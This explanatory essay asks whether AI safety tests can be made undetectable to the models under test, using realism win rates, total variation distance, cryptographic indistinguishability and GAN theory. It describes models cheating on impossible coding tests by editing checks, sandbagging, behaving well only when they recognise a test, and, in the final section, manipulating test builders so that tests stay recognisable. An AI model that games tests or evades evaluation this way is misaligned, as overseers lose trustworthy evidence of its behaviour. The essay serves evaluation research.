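# Generator-discriminator asymmetry and the limits of undetectable AI tests

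## Why an AI test must look like a real case

Before releasing an AI model, developers test it by placing it in constructed situations and recording what it does. The results are evidence about real use only if the model would behave the same way in a real situation. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in the two, and current models often can. Much recent research therefore aims to build tests that a model cannot recognise. Researchers do not yet know whether test builders can keep producing such tests as models grow more capable. The problem is hardest when the model under test is more capable than whatever wrote the test.

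For example, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took existing programming exercises, in which a model writes code and automatic checks test whether it works, and altered the checks so that no honest solution could pass. In the simplest illustration, the model has to write a function that reports whether a number is prime. The original check asserts that the function returns true for 7, and the altered check asserts that it does not, so a correct function fails. The instructions forbid the model to modify the checks and tell it to put the written specification first. The model can therefore pass only by cheating, for instance by adding a line that returns false whenever the input is 7, or by editing the check. GPT-5, the best performer of the eight models in the study, cheated on 54% of the tasks in one set drawn from real software projects.

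In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) set a similar trap in an ordinary coding task. A coding assistant receives a codebase with a real bug, for example in a module that writes HTML tables, and a test file containing one assertion that no fix can satisfy. The user asks for a fix and adds, "please don't remove or modify the tests, just the code."

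Suppose a model guesses that the impossible assertion is a test. It fixes the bug, leaves the assertion alone and reports the contradiction, which earns full marks. Later, a programmer gives the same model a repository in which a colleague has left a wrong assertion by mistake. Nothing in the repository suggests a test, and the model rewrites the assertion so that everything passes, without telling the programmer. The test measured only how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

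The model in this story is the *tested model*. The *test generator* is the person, program or AI model that builds the test and simulates its surroundings. Kissane and colleagues used an AI model running in Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one model plays the user and invents the output of every command the tested model runs. The programmer's repository is a *natural case*, a situation that arises in real use and that nobody made as a test. *Deployment* is real use of a model, where its actions have real effects. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is in a test, whether or not it says so.

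An impossible assertion also makes the codebase a *planted testbed*, meaning a model, codebase or dataset with a deliberately inserted flaw, so that the examiner knows the right answer in advance. Zhong and colleagues collected the transcripts in which models had cheated and used them to test other AI models as monitors. The monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on short algorithmic problems and 42–65% on the larger software tasks. Examiners can similarly test an AI system that does alignment research by giving it a model with a planted flaw and seeing whether it reports the flaw, though that flaw may also look planted.

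### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model's recognition that it is being tested harms tests of ability and tests of inclination differently. If a model breaks into a computer network during a test of ability, it has shown that it can, even if it knew it was being tested, because it still had to do the work. A failure is ambiguous, because the model might have held back to appear less dangerous, which researchers call sandbagging. Examiners can partly address this by training the model directly on the task and seeing whether its score jumps.

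Tests of what a model tends to do have no such remedy. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants inside an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. The researchers confirmed no sabotage, but they acknowledged that a model might sabotage only when it was highly confident that nobody would catch it. The result is equally consistent with such a model and a harmless one.

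Bad behaviour is also hard to interpret when a model recognises the test. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that control simulated robots. In one episode, the model identified the scene as a simulation in its written reasoning and considered that refusing might be correct. It then concluded that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured. This reveals little about whether it would pour for a real operator.

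### The pessimistic argument

The case against relying on behavioural tests has four premises.

1. Every test differs from natural cases in some way.
2. More capable models find more of the differences.
3. Test generators cannot remove the differences as fast as models learn to find them, above all when the generator is weaker than the tested model.
4. A model can act on what it recognises, and behave well in tests only.

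If all four hold, behavioural tests lose their value as evidence as models improve.

An examiner can give a language model the exact text that a real user once sent, so the claim that every test differs from natural cases is a little too strong. Differences can appear once the model opens a file or asks a question, because somebody then has to supply the response. Souly and colleagues found that, without enough guidance, the generator in Petri gave the tested model suspiciously convenient tools and returned obviously fake results from them. Kissane and colleagues examined how an AI judge picked out tests, and one reason the judge gave was that the transcript looked "too clean".

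Such flaws in the simulated surroundings produce *environment-driven awareness*. Souly and colleagues distinguish it from *task-driven awareness*, in which the model recognizes the test from the situation itself, however good the simulation is. They think task-driven awareness may be unavoidable, since many of the risks examiners care about arise only in high-stakes work that models probably do not yet do in deployment.

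*EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that frontier models can tell test transcripts from deployment transcripts at rates well above chance. The claim that generators cannot keep up is more contestable, but a series of disappointing attempts gives it some support. *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* reported that finding and fixing the features that gave one benchmark away was "quite a challenge". *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* found that a tool for writing lifelike user messages made the opening message of a test more realistic, but not the whole transcript.

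Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested this asymmetry directly in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write tests for two other models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They then showed each of these two models pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from deployment, and asked which was more realistic. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test as more realistic, and a rate of 50% would mean that the judge cannot tell the two apart. Opus 4.8 picked the test in 2% of pairs and GPT-5.5 in 1%. Refining each of the generator's moves raised these rates to 7% and 6%.

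*Measuring eval awareness the realism win rate is fragile* found that judges rated a test transcript as more realistic when it came second in the pair. For one judge, the order shifted the win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points, so small differences between win rates call for caution. If the order varies, a win rate near zero is stronger evidence that the judge can spot the test, because the judge must be doing so in both positions.

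There is less evidence that models act differently when they recognise a test. For the three open-weight models in *SayDo*, episodes were less often unsafe when the model's reasoning voiced suspicion of a test. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 24% of those episodes were unsafe, compared with 39% of the rest. This is a correlation, and the most blatant hazards might well prompt both suspicion and care. *SayDo* reports no systematic influence of awareness on outcomes. Experiments that intervene on the reasoning provide stronger evidence, and *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites one in which removing thoughts about being in a test could increase a model's covert actions. But Kissane and colleagues made their coding tests much more realistic and found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. Ahlqvist and colleagues say that current models rarely appear to game tests.

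So models can behave differently when they recognize a test, though it is unclear how often they do. The pessimist's argument depends only on the possibility. A safety test is meant to catch a model that would behave differently when unobserved, and an examiner cannot assume that the model being tested isn't one.

Passing a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour when the model can recognise tests. Consider a hypothetical model that cheats in half of the cases it believes are real and never in a case it recognises as a test. If it recognises no tests, it passes each one with probability 0.5 and passes ten independent tests about once in a thousand attempts, so ten passes would be strong evidence that a model does not cheat in this way. If it recognises nine tests in ten, it passes each one with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 and passes all ten about 60% of the time, so ten passes would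 be only weak evidence.

### Two meanings of the generator-discriminator gap

The phrase "generator-discriminator gap" often comes up in this argument, and it has two meanings. The older one compares how well a single model answers questions with how well it judges answers. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) credits Alex Gray with coining the name. It measures the gap as the average improvement in quality when the model writes two answers and picks the one it judges better, compared with writing only one. The gap was consistently positive, except on tasks that the model could not do at all. The paper also cautions that evaluating is not always easier than producing.

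In the debate over undetectable tests, the gap is between the test generator, which has to imitate natural cases, and the tested model, which acts as the *discriminator* (whatever tries to tell tests from natural cases). This gap can be wide simply because the tested model is more capable than the generator.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also had Sonnet 4.6 write tests for itself, and it judged its own test more realistic than the deployment transcript in only 10% of pairs. A difference in capability can't explain that figure, because the same model wrote and judged the tests. Sonnet 4.6 was better at noticing the marks of a test than at leaving them out. This gap is partly useful to test builders, because a generator can correct its drafts if it can consult a good judge of them.

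### The optimistic answer

Ahlqvist and colleagues built their method on that possibility. Before each move in a test, the generator drafts four candidate actions. A second copy of the tested model criticises each draft over two rounds to make it look more like deployment, and chooses between versions until one is left. With this method, the realism win rate for Sonnet 4.6 rose from 10% to 26%. The method uses two resources that the pessimistic argument tends to leave out. The generator can use a lot of computation on a single message, and it can draw on the tested model's own ability to spot fakes, which matters most when the generator is the weaker model.

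Criticisms borrowed from GPT-5.5 reflected the purpose of the test only about 9% of the time, against 49% for Opus 4.8, so they often led the generator to write a realistic scene that no longer tested what it should. A model that is hiding something might also deliberately give bad advice.

Test builders can also avoid writing much of the test by reusing real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. The model showed evaluation awareness about as often as in production traffic and far less often than in traditional tests. Simulating tools remained the weak point, as it is for Petri, because the test has to produce the responses a live website or file system would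 give. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) applies a related idea to longer work, starting from a real session and checking whether the continuation looks less real than the original.

Developers can monitor their own progress in a similar way. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model voices suspicion in safety tests and on deployment prompts, and treats a high rate in the tests as a sign that they look contrived. The comparison misses cases where the model recognizes a test but does not mention it.

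Examiners also have the advantage of secrecy, since they know which cases are tests and the model has to infer this from a single case. Developers can protect that advantage by keeping private codebases and descriptions of their methods out of the training data. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists limiting such exposure as one mitigation. A test may not have to imitate a real case perfectly, only well enough to leave the model unsure, because a model that cannot rule out a test during real use has a reason to behave well then too.

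The best evidence that a test can pass for real use comes from ordinary coding tasks. Souly and colleagues took tasks from their institute's real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and re-ran them in a simulation. When asked which of two transcripts came from a test, the models performed near chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. But the sabotage scenarios were still recognisable as tests in the same simulation. The realistic environment had removed most of the awareness caused by the environment, but not the awareness caused by the tasks themselves. Souly and colleagues add that such a test can still be valid, because if the same tasks came up as often in deployment as in testing, models would be equally suspicious there, and their behaviour in the test would still represent their behaviour in use.

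## What it means for two sources to be indistinguishable

Souly and colleagues' 62% and Ahlqvist and colleagues' win rates of 1% and 2% each measure how well one AI model told tests from deployment in one format. A definition of indistinguishability has to cover other observers too, including future ones. Statisticians define it for every possible observer, and cryptographers only for observers with limited resources.

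### The largest possible advantage

Treat the test generator as a random source of transcripts that produces some transcripts more often than others, and call its distribution P. Deployment is another such source, with distribution Q. A discriminator reads one transcript and answers "test" or "real". Its *distinguishing advantage* is the difference between two rates:

advantage = | Pr("test" on a transcript from P) − Pr("test" on a transcript from Q) |

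A discriminator that always answers "test" catches every test, but its advantage is zero because it also flags every natural case.

The *total variation distance*, or TV, is the largest advantage that any discriminator can reach, with no limit on its intelligence, its computing time or its knowledge of the two sources. Regol and Coates (2024), in *Categorical Generative Model Evaluation via Synthetic Distribution Coarsening*, use the equivalent formula

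TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where the sum runs over every possible transcript x. TV is 0 if the two sources produce every transcript equally often, and 1 if they have no transcript in common.

Suppose that a discriminator can see only whether a code repository has a commit history (the log of its past changes), and that 70% of tests and 20% of natural cases lack one. The best rule is to answer "test" when the history is missing, and its advantage is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. The formula gives the same value, ½ × (|0.70 − 0.20| + |0.30 − 0.80|) = 0.50.

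This rule misses 30% of tests and wrongly flags 20% of natural cases, so its error rates add up to 50%, which is 1 − TV. No discriminator can have error rates that add up to less than 1 − TV, as Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) explain in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. The best discriminator reaches that limit by choosing the source that was more likely to produce the transcript. If half of all cases are tests, it is right (1 + TV)/2 of the time, or 75% in the example.

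Real transcripts differ from test transcripts in many ways, and a discriminator may notice only a few. Regol and Coates show that grouping outcomes more coarsely can lower the total variation (TV) distance but never raise it. The TV distance measured on a single feature is therefore a lower bound on the full distance. If a test builder adds realistic commit histories, the other differences remain.

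Ruling out every difference between two sources is much harder than finding one. Suppose a statistician knows one distribution exactly and wants to tell whether another is identical to it or at least some fixed distance away. Regol and Coates note that this takes a number of samples on the order of the square root of the number of possible outcomes. A text of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible forms, so the statistician would need on the order of 10²³⁵ samples in the worst case, where the difference could lie anywhere. Still, test builders can't demonstrate by sampling alone that their tests are undetectable, although they can demonstrate that tests are detectable.

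Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) met this difficulty in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* To estimate the TV between web text and the output of GPT-2, an early language model, they sorted its vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The estimate fell as the model grew. But a ranking based on coarse groups can reverse when finer differences are counted, as Regol and Coates warn, so this is only weak evidence that the true distance fell. Sadasivan and colleagues also found a decrease in a toy language simple enough to compute the distance exactly.

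### Undetectable to which observers

Total variation distance (TV) allows for observers that nobody could build. Cryptographers had reason to weaken this standard, because a code only has to resist opponents who could exist. *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) proposed a way to encrypt messages so that an opponent with limited computing power cannot feasibly learn anything useful from the encrypted text. Andrew Yao used the same idea to define pseudorandom strings as those that no efficient program can tell from coin flips.

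Goldwasser (2002) gives the formal definition in *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography*. Take two sources, X and Y, that produce strings of k bits. They are *computationally indistinguishable* if, for every efficient algorithm A and every constant c > 0,

| Pr(A answers 1 on a string from X) − Pr(A answers 1 on a string from Y) | < 1/kᶜ

once k is large enough. "Efficient" means that the running time of A grows no faster than some fixed power of k. The left-hand side is the distinguishing advantage again. The condition requires it to be *negligible*, which means that it shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and so on.

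Two sources can be far apart in TV and still meet this condition. A program that stretches a random 100-bit seed into 200 bits can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, so its TV from truly random strings is almost 1. An observer with unlimited time could almost always tell the two sources apart by trying every seed, but an observer who can't try that many may do no better than guess. Goldwasser reports that efficiently constructible pairs of this kind exist if and only if one-way functions do, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Cryptographers assume that such functions exist but have not proved it.

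An AI test has no length k that its builder can increase until the discriminator's advantage vanishes. A more useful definition fixes a class of discriminators and a tolerance. Tests are then indistinguishable from deployment for that class if no member has an advantage above, say, 0.05. Goldwasser allows for this kind of change, noting that one could limit any other computational resource instead of running time. For AI tests, the description of the class should state which models it includes, how long they may reason, which tools they have, what they know about the test builder's methods, and how many transcripts they see. Without this description, the claim that a test is "undetectable" is incomplete. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 differed dramatically in how well they spotted tests when judging the same transcripts.

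The definition also applies only to sources. Goldwasser points out that calling a single string indistinguishable makes no sense, because either source could have produced it. Likewise, only a test generator, not a single transcript, can be undetectable to some class of models.

If the generator stays the same and models improve, the class of discriminators grows, and the best advantage any of them can achieve can only rise, up to the total variation distance (TV) between the two sources. A test builder can therefore try to reduce the TV, for instance by reusing real material, or rely on limits in what the tested model can notice, but only a small TV protects a test against every future model.

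### How small advantages add up

Sadasivan and colleagues argued that detecting AI-written text becomes harder as language models imitate people more closely. Chakraborty and colleagues replied that detection is nearly always possible if the detector has enough samples from the same writer, such as all the posts from one social media account. The same reasoning applies to a model that is given many tests from one generator.

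A discriminator that answers "test" on 55% of tests and 45% of natural cases has an advantage of 0.1 and is wrong on 45% of single transcripts. If it sees 100 independent transcripts from the same source and goes with the majority of its answers, it is wrong about 16% of the time. It will answer "test" about 55 times if the source is the generator and about 45 times if the source is deployment, and the count typically varies by about 5. With 400 transcripts, the expected counts are 220 and 180, the typical variation is about 10, and the error falls to about 2%.

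In general, with an advantage of d per item, the two expected counts differ by d × n after n items, while the random scatter grows only with the square root of n. The difference clearly exceeds the scatter once n is on the order of 1/d². Chakraborty and colleagues derive the same scaling for AI-written text.

Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, state the standard result that the number of items needed to tell two known sources P and Q apart is proportional to 1/H², where H is the Hellinger distance and H² = Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))². According to *Communication-constrained hypothesis testing* (2022), H² is at least TV² and at most 2 × TV, where TV is the total variation distance. The number of items needed is therefore between the order of 1/TV and 1/TV².

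Detection is fast when tests contain a rare but unmistakable flaw. Suppose 10% of tests include a tool output that no real system could return. The total variation distance is again 0.1. A discriminator that checks only for such outputs never flags real use, and misses a series of 22 tests with probability 0.9²² ≈ 0.10. The discriminator with the 55/45 split needs about 270 transcripts to bring the sum of its error rates down to 0.10. A test builder facing both problems should remove the unmistakable flaw first.

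Replacing a few items in a series of tests would hardly slow a discriminator down. Vallinayagam and colleagues show that contamination below the order of H² changes the number of items needed by at most a constant factor. In the 55/45 example, H² is about 0.01. Keeping each test close to deployment works better, because the TV between two series of n independent items is at most n times the TV between single items. If the TV is 0.0001 per test, an observer's advantage over a series of 1,000 tests is at most 0.1.

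A model can pool its impressions in this way only if it remembers them, as an AI agent can when it keeps notes between tasks or is in the middle of a long session. Kissane and colleagues let their tests run for up to 60 turns, and every simulated tool output gives the tested model another sample of the same generator's work. These samples are not independent, since a flaw in one output often recurs in the next, so the formula for independent items does not apply directly.

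A model that starts every conversation afresh cannot pool evidence across conversations, so even after ten thousand tests from one generator, its advantage on the next test is still d. Training on transcripts of old tests may teach the model what that generator's work looks like. This would bring d closer to the total variation distance (TV), which remains the limit for a single transcript. Pooling also fails when tests and real tasks arrive in random order, because the origin of one transcript then gives no information about the origin of the next.

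### How researchers measure recognition

The simplest measure is *stated awareness*, the share of transcripts in which the tested model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. This is a lower bound on recognition, because a model can recognize a test without saying so. It also needs to be compared with the rate in real use, where models sometimes suspect a test too. When Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 harmful requests from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the models voiced suspicion in about 1% of cases. Subtracting the rate on natural cases from the rate on tests gives the advantage of a discriminator that relies only on what the model writes, and the total variation distance (TV) must be at least that large.

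Researchers can also show a model the finished transcript and ask how realistic it looks. These *after-the-fact ratings* pick up suspicion that the tested model never voiced, but they are poorly calibrated. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 rate transcripts from 0 to 10, it sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests, and its scores for real transcripts clustered at both ends of the scale. An average rating of 4 for a set of tests is therefore hard to interpret without the same judge's ratings of real sessions.

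The *AUC* (area under the curve) doesn't require a calibrated judge because it depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen test a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen natural case, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the judge can't tell the two apart, and 1 means it ranks every test above every natural case. A judge that gives every natural case a score of 8 and every test a 9 is badly calibrated, but its AUC is 1.

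The realism win rate gets at the same ordering by direct comparison. Kissane and colleagues measure it as follows:

1. Run a test and save its transcript.
2. Collect a set of transcripts from deployment. One of their sets held 25 sessions from the first author's own use of Claude Code.
3. Show a judge model the test transcript next to one of the deployment transcripts, and ask it to reason about which one is the test.
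4. Repeat this for every deployment transcript in the set.
5. Record the share of pairs in which the judge chose wrongly, and average that share over all the tests.

They found that the win rate varied more smoothly than the ratings, which makes it easier to see whether a change to the generator has helped. But the win rate has its own biases. A weak judge makes any test look realistic. The judge also has advantages over the tested model, since it reads a finished transcript, has a real one beside it, and knows that exactly one of the two is a test. The tested model sees a single case and has to decide how to act before the case is over.

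### From a win rate to a distance

A win rate of w means that the judge chose correctly in a fraction 1 − w of the pairs. If the judge gives each transcript a suspicion score and picks the one with the higher score as the test, it is right exactly when the test scores higher than the natural case. Its pairwise accuracy therefore equals the AUC of its scores.

Sadasivan and colleagues prove that no discriminator can have an AUC above a limit set by the TV:

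AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

To prove this, suppose the judge flags every transcript whose score passes some threshold. The AUC is the area under the curve that plots the share of tests flagged against the share of natural cases flagged as the threshold moves. At every threshold, the share of tests flagged exceeds the share of natural cases flagged by at most the TV, and neither share can exceed 1. The curve therefore never goes above a line that starts at height TV, rises at 45 degrees and levels off at 1. The area under that line is ½ + TV − TV²/2, so the AUC can't be larger than that.

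The limit also holds for a judge that compares the two transcripts directly, because the best possible comparison still amounts to scoring each one separately. It computes P(x)/Q(x) for each transcript and picks the one with the higher ratio.

Putting 1 − w in place of the AUC gives 1 − w ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2. This rearranges to (1 − TV)² ≤ 2w, and so, for win rates up to 50%,

TV ≥ 1 − √(2w)

The table applies this to the win rates from Ahlqvist and colleagues for tests written by Sonnet 4.6. It also applies it to two win rates from Kissane and colleagues, who ran their generator with and without real system prompts, tools and codebases.

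| Tests and judge | Win rate | TV is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Ahlqvist and colleagues, judge Opus 4.8 | 2% | 0.80 |
| The same judge, after refinement | 7% | 0.63 |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues, judge Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 0.55 |
| The same judge, after refinement | 26% | 0.28 |
| Kissane and colleagues, standard generator | 4.6% | 0.70 |
| Kissane and colleagues, generator with real materials | 32.8% | 0.19 |

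These are minimum values, and the true distance may be much larger. In the commit-history example, the best judge names the transcript without a history and guesses when the two transcripts are alike, so it is wrong in 25% of pairs. The formula then gives a TV of at least 0.29, but the actual value is 0.50. Sadasivan and colleagues show that their limit is exact for some pairs of sources, so no formula that uses only the win rate can give a higher minimum in every case.

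A high win rate does not show that the total variation (TV) distance is small, because a judge that guesses at random gives every test a win rate of 50%, however crude the test is. If the judge were the best possible one, a win rate of w would mean a TV distance of at most 1 − 2w, and a win rate of 26% would put it between 0.28 and 0.48. But nobody knows how close an AI judge comes to this.

### What the comparison transcripts have to represent

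The conversion also assumes that the comparison transcripts represent real use. A win rate measures the distance between the tests and the transcripts the researchers happened to collect. Suppose every comparison transcript is under ten turns long and every test is 60 turns long. A judge that only counts turns will be right about every pair, giving a win rate of 0% and a TV of 1. Those figures are correct for the two collections, but if programmers often run 60-turn sessions in deployment, the tested model can infer little from length about whether it is in a test. A difference in topic can cause the same problem, for example if the tests all concern plotting software and the comparison transcripts all concern websites.

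Write R for the source of the comparison transcripts. Then

TV(P, Q) ≥ TV(P, R) − TV(R, Q)

so any mismatch between the collected transcripts and real use comes straight off the minimum. A win rate of 2% puts the tests at least 0.80 from the comparison set. If that set is itself 0.50 away from deployment, the tests need only be 0.30 away from deployment. Test builders can look for this problem by giving a second judge nothing but the length and topic of each transcript. If it does as well as the full judge, a low win rate may reflect the choice of comparison transcripts more than any lack of realism.

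Kissane and colleagues suspected that their judge was using a shortcut of this kind. The Claude Code sessions were mostly low-stakes work, so the judge could choose the more harmful situation as the test. They added harmful and unusual WildChat conversations to a second comparison set and had the judge compare real transcripts with one another. Sonnet 4.5 consistently mistook the harmful conversations for tests, while Gemini 3 Pro did so less often.

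For such a judge, the fairer target for a test built around a harmful request is the win rate that real harmful requests achieve against the same comparison set, not 50%.

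## What generative adversarial networks show

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are a standard machine-learning method for making a generator's output hard to detect. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) proposed training two neural networks against each other. The generator turns random noise into samples, such as images of faces, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample is real rather than generated. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Ideally, the discriminator ends up unable to tell generated samples from real ones, just as a test builder would like an AI to be unable to tell tests from real use.

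### The game and its ideal end

Let p_data(x) be the probability of a sample x in the real data, p_gen(x) its probability under the generator, and D(x) the discriminator's estimate that x is real. The two networks compete over one score:

V = E_data[log D(x)] + E_gen[log(1 − D(x))]

E_data is an average over real samples and E_gen an average over generated ones. V is high when D is close to 1 on real samples and close to 0 on generated ones, so the discriminator tries to raise V and the generator tries to lower it. Training repeats three steps:

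1. Draw a batch of real samples and a batch of generated ones.
2. Adjust the discriminator to raise V.
3. Generate new samples and adjust the generator to lower V. The adjustment uses the derivatives of D, which show how a small change in each pixel would change the discriminator's estimate.

If the generator stays fixed, the best discriminator is easy to find. Each x contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_gen(x) log(1 − D(x)) to the score. Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives

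D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x))

This is the probability that x is real when half of all samples are real.

In the earlier example, 20% of real code repositories and 70% of test repositories lack a commit history. The table shows the best discriminator's estimates as the generator changes this feature, assuming it can change nothing else.

| Generated repositories without a history | D(no history) | D(history) | V |
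|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.22 | 0.73 | −1.12 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.46 | −1.33 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.39 |

At first, a history makes a repository look real, so the generator includes histories more often. If it leaves only 5% of its repositories without one, a missing history becomes a sign of a real repository, and the generator has to include fewer. When 20% lack a history, as in real repositories, the feature carries no information and the discriminator can only guess. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that, against the best discriminator, V can't fall below −log 4 (about −1.39), and that the generator reaches this value only by matching the real distribution exactly.

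The discriminator has to keep learning for this to work. If its estimates stayed as they are in the first row, the generator's best response would be to give every repository a history. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that a generator trained too long against an unchanged discriminator can collapse in this way and produce too little variety.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright et al., 2026) points out that judges with fixed tastes create the same problem. It discusses an experiment in which judges picked a GPT model over a real person as the human 70% of the time. On the paper's reading, the judges distinguished the two quite well but swapped the labels. Real people give varied answers, and a model that always gives the most human-sounding one will beat them. Similarly, a realism win rate of 70% would show that tests still differ from deployment,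 because a judge that reversed its answers would be right 70% of the time.

Goodfellow and colleagues also prove that training converges to the ideal outcome if both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and the generator's probabilities can be adjusted directly. Real networks don't meet these conditions.

### What a limited discriminator can miss

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, studied what it means for a generator to fool a discriminator of limited size. They consider a discriminator with p parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) and a generator that has only memorised m real examples and replays them at random. They prove that once m is on the order of p/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, a discriminator of that size will almost certainly have an advantage of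 no more than ε.

The proof works because networks with p parameters can behave in only a limited number of meaningfully different ways, so a large enough random sample gives nearly the right average for all these networks at once. Showing the discriminator more real examples doesn't help, because its size is the constraint.

For a discriminator with a million parameters and an ε of 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million, so a generator that replays 100 million stored photographs could leave this discriminator doing little better than guessing. But the total variation distance between its output and real photographs would be close to 1, since a new photograph is almost never on the stored list. An observer who had the list could tell the two sources apart nearly every time.

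Fooling a given observer is therefore a much weaker condition than matching the natural source. For a discriminator with 100 million parameters, the theorem's guarantee requires a list 100 times as long. Such a discriminator might detect the repetition in the shorter list, but the theorem doesn't imply that it would.

In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) used the birthday paradox to estimate how many different images a trained generator can produce. If a source produces N equally likely items, a sample of roughly √N items has about an even chance of containing a duplicate. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) recounts that batches of about 400 generated faces contained a near-duplicate at least half the time, which suggests the generator could produce only about 400², or 160,000, distinct faces. A test builder could use the same check. If batches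 of 20 generated tests often contain two with essentially the same plot, the generator probably has only a few hundred plots.

The theorem gives little reassurance about large language models. For a discriminator with 100 billion parameters, the same formula gives 10 trillion examples, whereas Ahlqvist and colleagues based their main experiment on 149 scenario descriptions. Shorter lists may fool a tested model, since it is probably not the best discriminator of its size, but the theorem doesn't show that they will. *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs* (2022) argues, from a cryptographic assumption about pseudorandom generators, that even a generator that wins the GAN game may not have learned the real distribution.

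### Where building tests differs from training a GAN

A GAN needs many real samples. Test builders have real samples of ordinary work, such as the ChatGPT conversations that Williams and colleagues reused. For dangerous situations there may be no natural cases to copy, so the generator would have no real data distribution (p_data) to match.

A GAN's generator also gets exact feedback from the discriminator, while a test builder may see only what the tested model writes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of tests and Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5%. But the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. A builder who looked only at unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer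 model was easier to fool.

Builders can get better feedback by asking the model directly or by using copies of it as critics, as Ahlqvist and colleagues do. Builders can also look at the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built simple detectors called linear probes from the average difference between a model's activations in testing and deployment contexts. This difference defines a direction, and a probe can score a new transcript by how far its activations lie in that direction.

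However, a probe may detect a prompt's format rather than a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) found that standard probes labelled more than 94% of deployment prompts as evaluations when the prompts were in a benchmark format. A builder who optimised tests against such a probe might change only their formatting.

Kang and colleagues propose training a GAN-style discriminator on the full internal state of the model that talks to simulated users. They argue that if the discriminator can't find a difference there, the model can't use one either. This would let a builder detect suspicion that never appears in the model's output. But the discriminator has limits too, so its failure to find a difference would not prove that the model has no usable clue.

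Feedback can also become uninformative when the discriminator is much better than the generator. Early in GAN training, the discriminator confidently rejects every generated sample, and small improvements barely change the score. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore have the generator maximise log D(x), which gives a stronger signal when D is near zero. A builder whose tests win only 1% of comparisons with real transcripts has a similar problem, because nearly every draft loses. Comparing drafts with each other, as Ahlqvist and colleagues do, still shows which is better. Critics can also explain in words what looks wrong.

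The two networks in a GAN improve together, whereas a developer trains the tested model separately and later replaces it with a stronger one. GAN research suggests that a generator can stop fooling the discriminator after such a replacement. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) froze a generator and trained a new discriminator against it from scratch. The discriminator became almost perfectly accurate, sometimes in fewer than 50 training steps, even when the generated images looked remarkably good.

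New discriminators can also use flaws that many generators share. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) collected fake images from 11 generators and found that a classifier trained on images from only one of them generalised well to the others. Changing the generator may therefore not remove the clues that a new discriminator has learned to use.

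Test builders have the new model before its release, so they can repeat the process with copies of it as critics. They also have to measure realism again, since a high win rate against the old model doesn't show that the new one will be fooled.

### When the tested model has a reason to mislead

Training rewards a GAN's discriminator only for correct labels. A model being tested has learned to do many other things, and if it is the kind of model that safety tests are meant to catch, it may have a reason to give false answers.

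A model that behaves well only in tests could try to keep them recognisable. When asked to choose between draft tests, it might pick those in which every file has the same unusual timestamp and call them more realistic. The builder would then produce tests with a mark the model can identify. If copies of the model also judge the finished transcripts, the win rate could rise while the tests become easier for the model to recognise. The copies would not need to communicate, because each might arrive at the same strategy by itself.

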